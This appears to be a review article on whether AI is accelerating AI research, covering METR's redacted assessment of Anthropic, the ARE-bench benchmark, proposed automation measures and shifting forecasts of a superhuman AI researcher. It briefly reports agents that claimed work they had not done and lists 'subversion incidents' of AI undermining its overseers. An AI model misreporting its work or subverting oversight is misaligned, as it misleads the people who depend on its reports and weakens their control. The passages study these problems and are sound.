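METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to and how much of the change is due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company between mid-August and late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models,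 mostly for analyzing the data. METR could see performance data for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one. METR compared the growth of this index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

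| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |

The 95% interval covers random error within one analysis, while the second row shows how the result varies with the choice of analysis. At the low end of that row, Anthropic has hardly accelerated. METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The public numbers alone support the claim that Anthropic has probably sped up, by an uncertain amount. METR's more definite estimate of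 "about twice" also depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, so AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause.

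METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life", so the assessment does not imply that Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers. Together, these findings suggest that a company can roughly double its pace using AI that still needs people to direct it, the possibility METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in February.

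### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because some confidential details might help rival developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of which research methods work would help competitors and might speed up the whole industry.

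The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore can't check the 80% figure or see which parts of the research AI has sped up. Even with full access they might not agree, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

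Other parts of the process also limit what outsiders can conclude. METR had not yet reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledges it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

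An earlier disclosure shows why access still matters. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. The private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR read that version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

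### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, the top of her estimate of 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

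Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labor and the computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each:

progress ∝ √labor × √experiment compute

If only labor increases, doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, making new ones harder to find. Cotra therefore estimates a labor speed-up of around ten, with wide uncertainty. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

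The agreement offers limited reassurance because the square roots are an assumption and self-reported speed-ups at Anthropic have varied enormously from person to person. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress would take 3^(1/0.7), or 4.8 times the labor, before any allowance for harder ideas. Still, if METR's estimate is about right and AI is the main cause, researchers are getting far more than twice as much done.

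### ARE-bench: real sessions as repeatable tests

Company records can't support a fair comparison between models, because each session happened once, with one model and one person steering it. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the realism of such records while making the tests repeatable. They built the 75 tasks in *ARE-bench* from agent sessions and complete workspaces, which they collected from the projects of researchers they had recruited.

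One session has 42 requests, and its task starts at the 31st, where the researcher wanted a paper restructured. The conversion works roughly like this:

1. The benchmark's makers choose a request that is fairly difficult and has a checkable outcome.
2. They summarize the earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task on average. They leave out plans that the original agent proposed but never carried out, because those could give away a solution.
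3. They rebuild the workspace as it was just before the request, without tidying it. It contains 41 files on average, including failed attempts and outdated drafts.
4. They write a hidden checklist of what the researcher wanted. The researcher's later complaints help to reveal unstated expectations, but an expectation stays on the list only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the time.
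5. They test the automated judge on the original agent's work, an empty submission and a convincing fake.

The agent passes a task only if it meets every condition, and each task has about 16. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9% and cost 2.6 times as much per run. The other five models scored below 40%. When models failed a task, they usually met nearly all of its conditions. The gap between the best and worst models was 40 points on whole tasks but only 13 points on individual conditions.

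The most useful result is that pass rates fell when the judge graded the same work against more criteria. When it checked only the requested files and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of the tasks. When it also checked the work against earlier decisions and the contents of the workspace, they passed 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. In one task, the agent had to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got it running again, and the model learned in both. One attempt met all 20 conditions, but the other met only 16 because the agent had changed parts of the method that a reference paper in the workspace required. A researcher who saw only that the program was running could have spent weeks on results from the wrong experiment.

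This is close to what a supervisor wants from an intern who joins a project halfway through. It also shows a weakness in company records, because a classifier that detects a program running again may count a success even when the agent has broken an agreement made three weeks earlier.

ARE-bench and OpenAI's figures are both biased because they leave out work whose outcome nobody can check. ARE-bench also gives the agent a summary of the decisions still in force, which an agent doing real research would have to remember or look up. Even so, design and execution were among the three hardest of the seven research stages for every model, which matches the weaknesses experts found in whole research projects.

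### Measures that would make company figures comparable

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% are not on the same scale. Anthropic's figure is for its least-specified coding tasks, while OpenAI's is the share of research tasks of a certain estimated length that agents finished without intervention. OpenAI wants shared standards and argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

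Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. They include tests and staff surveys of the kinds already in use, but many of the others track how a company changes as AI takes over work:

| Measure | What the company or an outsider would record |
|---|---|
| Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours between kinds of work |
| Headcount | How many researchers the company employs |
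| Compute distribution | How the company divides its computing power between uses |
| Capital share | How much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, rather than wages |
| High-stakes decisions | Where AI takes part in important choices |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without asking |
| Subversion incidents | When AI systems undermine the people or controls overseeing them |

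Measures of automation such as capital share and headcount are each weak on their own. Capital share rises whenever a company buys chips, even if its AI agents do nothing useful, and headcount can fall because the company is short of money. Chan and colleagues accept this and recommend using the measures together. If researchers spent far less time writing code, the company hired fewer of them, and the pace of research still rose, it would be hard to explain all three without automation.

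Several measures concern oversight rather than speed. If a company's agents produce ten times as much code, people need to check more of it, and they may understand it less well because they didn't write it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Agent-workdays and benchmark scores would not show this gap.

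OpenAI has begun to publish something close to part of this list. Its November post covers agent use relative to labor costs, how researchers spend their time and what they think of working with AI. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It showed METR its staffing and compute data but dropped the check on how it splits computing power between safety and capabilities, one form of compute distribution.

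Confidentiality is the main obstacle, as the METR redactions show. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures privately to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outsiders can also estimate headcount and compute from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they would not let anyone check a particular company's claim to have built an AI intern. For that, companies would have to agree on who counts as a researcher, what counts as an intervention and how to treat uncertain cases. They would also have to let an outside body apply one classifier to a random sample of each company's sessions.

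## How test results have changed forecasts of AI progress

In 2024, when agents could do far less than they can now, Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers what would happen if a model could pass the engineering tests that evaluators were then building. Six thought such a model would automate a substantial share of their working hours (Owen, 2024, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*).

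In one sample test, the agent receives a language model's code and trained weights. It has to replace the attention calculation with a version that skips most of the computation, then fine-tune and evaluate the model. In another, the agent has to find a bug in how a program orders simultaneous operations on a graphics chip. One researcher said that a model able to do the attention task would take over 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

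Most of the eight researchers expected a large effect because coding and debugging took up most of a project, even for senior people. Choosing a hypothesis and planning the work mattered a great deal but went quickly. They disagreed mainly about timing. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. Six of the eight doubted that models would pass the tests in the near future.

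Models now pass much harder tests of the same kind, including many of the tasks in FrontierCS 2. The two most optimistic researchers therefore came closest to predicting the timing, and less than half of the five years they forecast has passed.

It is harder to say whether the six were right about the effect. If AI took over 60% of a researcher's hours and nothing else changed, the researcher would get through 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much work. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which would require AI to take over at least 92% of the old work. More likely, researchers now do different work, including more of the tasks that agents do easily. Two of the eight had predicted that a model able to pass these tests, but not harder and more open-ended ones, would have little value. That prediction looks wrong if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent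 acceleration.

### What a doubling time implies

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend, and small differences in the trend soon become large ones. If something doubles every *d* months, its growth in a year is

growth = 2^(12/d)

In METR's first study of time horizons, the long-run doubling time was seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The table extends both rates from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

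| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | June 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | September 2027 | October 2028 |

These are the dates at which a model would complete such tasks half the time. Models would reach an 80% success rate later.

The doubling time has also been getting shorter, and forecasters disagree about whether to extend that change too. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. Year-long tasks would then arrive around the end of April 2028, about five months earlier than in the table. After that the two forecasts separate completely, because all the remaining doublings, however many there are, fit into

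3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Nobody can tell from a few years of noisy data whether doublings are speeding up like this or each taking the same amount of time.

### What must hold for a trend to continue

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that its causes will continue. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: larger first rounds of training, reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and better scaffolds. All four have kept working so far. But companies can't multiply their spending on chips every year forever, and if that growth slows, the trend will continue only if AI speeds up research enough to make up the difference.

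A forecaster also has to know what point on the trend corresponds to the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used to rely on METR's time horizons to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

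They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the speed-up that engineers at AI companies get from AI. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today and the excess doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. Uplift is closer to the event being forecast than a test score is. However, much of the evidence comes from people's estimates of their own speed, which vary enormously.

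### The objection that capability scales have no equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that we can't say progress is speeding up or slowing down without a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature, but test scores usually don't. If one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't say that student is 50% better.

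Lewis shows that if each extra minute of time horizon represented the same gain in capability, a single update would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, an increase of 426 minutes.

His explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult who remembers the multiplication table can answer a multiplication question in a second, while a child has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do in an hour. If the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rises steadily, its time horizon will therefore grow exponentially. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points in the share of tasks completed. When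 progress is plotted as that share, it looks like a straight line that got steeper in 2024.

Lewis suspects that even the steeper part may come from the tests. METR's suite combines a set of very short, single-step tasks with a set of longer ones. A long task requires many steps to go right, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 97%, it gains two percentage points on single-step tasks, but its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 54%. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up when it moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

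The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, may have a similar problem. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index is supposed to correct for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models and may do so properly.

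The objection matters little for forecasts about specific events. The forecast "By September 2027 a model will complete half of METR's month-long tasks" is true or false whatever the units. The objection matters more for claims about speed. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled, partly by comparing the slope of Anthropic's version of the ECI in two periods. That comparison assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. METR also relied on interviews and confidential data, which don't depend on that assumption, but readers can't see most of them.

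### Acceleration in programming and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to the older results on each measure and checks which best predicts the results of the next six months.

The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the data don't show how fast future progress will be.

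The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its unusual machine learning problems are closer in subject to AI research than the mathematics index is. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, and notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Lewis instead points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark rather than a set of easy tests joined to harder and sharper ones, so we would expect it to show no speed-up if the speed-up elsewhere came from the tests.

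If Epoch AI is right, AI progress has accelerated, but perhaps only in some areas. Companies can train models by trial and error wherever a program can check the answer, which is easiest in programming and mathematics. In that case, forecasters should extrapolate the fast trend for writing and optimizing code, but be much more cautious about doing so for choosing experiments.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

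The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives one forecaster's median date for AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That date was 2032 in December 2024, partly because models had scored higher on RE-Bench than the forecaster expected. It moved to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The July change followed corrections to the group's model and evidence of "downlift", apparently METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers.

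The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The dates hardly changed in August.

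The largest revision came on November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out how much faster progress was because of AI. With METR's main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace and its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase, the answer is

1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.7

Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, less than three months old, had given this a chance of less than 4%.

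All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

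| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software R&D uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
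| Self-reported labor uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several use figures from Anthropic or its staff, and the full model gives a date of February only because the group discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

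METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. AI's contribution would then be 1 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 1.24, a much weaker reason to change a forecast. When a measurement falls in the least likely 4% of a model's predicted outcomes, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

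The February date has another weakness. In the typical run that the group kept, AI systems already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations and the direct tests of judgment, in which models were still behind researchers. Better models have come out since those tests, but most of the gap would have had to close within a few months.

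The proviso about a deliberate slowdown may also matter soon. On December 1, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed a report that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model and introducing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. Two weeks make little difference to a forecast for 2027, but a longer delay could make the forecast's date wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

### Other forecasters

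*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on how AI is speeding up research, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago, since METR's assessment mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

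This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the companies, but less so of those who had given their statements less weight, because a company that wants investors has reason to exaggerate its progress. An outside check that produces the same number as the company's is still new evidence.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, raises its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The increase came from software engineering (SWE) alone, where the author had seen agents complete very large programming tasks that are easy to check. The post also predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have time horizons of years or even decades on such tasks, as long as they don't need many new ideas. METR's figure of 27 hours is far lower, but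 its tasks are not restricted in the same way, so it doesn't settle whether the prediction was right. The difference does show how much a time horizon depends on which tasks an evaluator includes.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took their six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

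| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

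Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were well above average but still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, predicting an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026. METR's November result, a 50% horizon of 27 hours, is consistent with this. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than a 50% horizon, which implies an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected AI's ability to have new insights to lag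 further behind its ability to answer hard questions with known answers.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equal progress. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that have barely moved may be about to rise quickly.

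Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, the survey's closest test to AI research. They were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 12.6 points too low on computer use. So people have sometimes predicted progress well a year ahead, at least on particular tests. Most of the forecasts Todd scored looked further ahead, so errors in the growth rate had more time to compound.

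Forecasters were also right about the economic effects, which matter more to most people. They mostly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. They underestimated how well models would do on tests and how much customers would pay for them, but not how much the wider economy would change. Similarly, an AI company's models might do superbly on research tests but speed up its research much less than those results suggest.

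### Whether faster engineering is enough

One of the two main views on what these results imply for AI research is that models can speed it up sharply without good judgment. The researchers in Owen's interviews spent most of their time on implementation, and models now do a lot of it. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled while people still make the important decisions. Agents can also make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. If a senior researcher would choose the best three of 50 ideas, a company with enough computing power can have agents test all 50.

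Models' judgment is improving as well. METR's staff think more highly of the evaluations that models design than they did a year ago, and in *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 met many more of the scientists' conditions than Opus 4.8 did. If faster engineering produces better models sooner, and those models have better judgment, people will do less and less of the work.

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues, who ran the shadow evaluations, represent the other view, that the slowest step sets the pace. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, shows why this matters. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster,

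overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Take a project that needs 100 hours of work, 80 of them on coding and running experiments. If agents make those 80 hours 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.8 hours. The other 20 hours, spent on choosing questions, interpreting results and deciding what to do next, stay the same. The project now takes 20.8 hours, so it is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 100) = 4.8

times as fast. Making the agents ten times faster again would raise this only to 4.98, and nothing they did to the 80 hours could raise it above 5. But if the other 20 hours became just twice as fast, the overall speed-up would nearly double, to 9.3. Once engineering is cheap, a small gain in judgment is worth more than an enormous gain in coding speed.

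The slow part may even grow, because an agent that produces ten times as many results gives people ten times as much to check. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that when an agent reports that a new method failed, it's hard to know whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Unless people can trust the agent, someone has to repeat part of the work to find out. Agents in *Into the Unknown* often reported work they hadn't done, so this checking is still necessary.

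Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they don't. Testing all 50 ideas saves some of the 20 hours spent choosing three. But each test needs chips, and a large training run takes weeks no matter how quickly an agent writes the code. In Cotra's calculation, which accounts for these limits, a tenfold increase in labor alone speeds up algorithmic progress only about threefold.

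The two views are therefore closer on the present than they seem, though they differ on what happens next. Both are compatible with agents doing most of the engineering, researchers getting several times as much done, and a company's progress doubling.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The pace of progress inside the companies is the most direct evidence of whether human judgment is holding research back. If METR repeated its assessment of Anthropic in the second half of 2027 and found that models were improving four or five times as fast as before 2025, it would be hard to argue that it was. If they were still improving only about twice as fast, after another year in which time horizons grew tenfold, that would suggest that engineering was no longer the limit. METR would need to account for changes in computing power, since a company can also speed up by buying chips or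 slow down because it can't get enough of them.

Tests of judgment could give an answer sooner. If the first view is right, newer models' work will get much better grades from the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers, and agents will start to drop failing approaches without being told. If the engineering in such projects keeps improving but these researchers keep rejecting the models' papers for the same reasons, that would support the second view. A few more papers would not be enough, because two researchers can easily differ by a point or two when grading the same work.

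Companies could also publish how many hours people spend on each finished result, including time spent checking it. If the first view is right, this number should keep falling, even for projects whose results no program can score. If the second is right, it should level off once agents do nearly all the coding, with most of the remaining hours going to review and decisions. OpenAI already collects data on how its researchers spend their time, so it could report separate figures for work that programs can and can't check.
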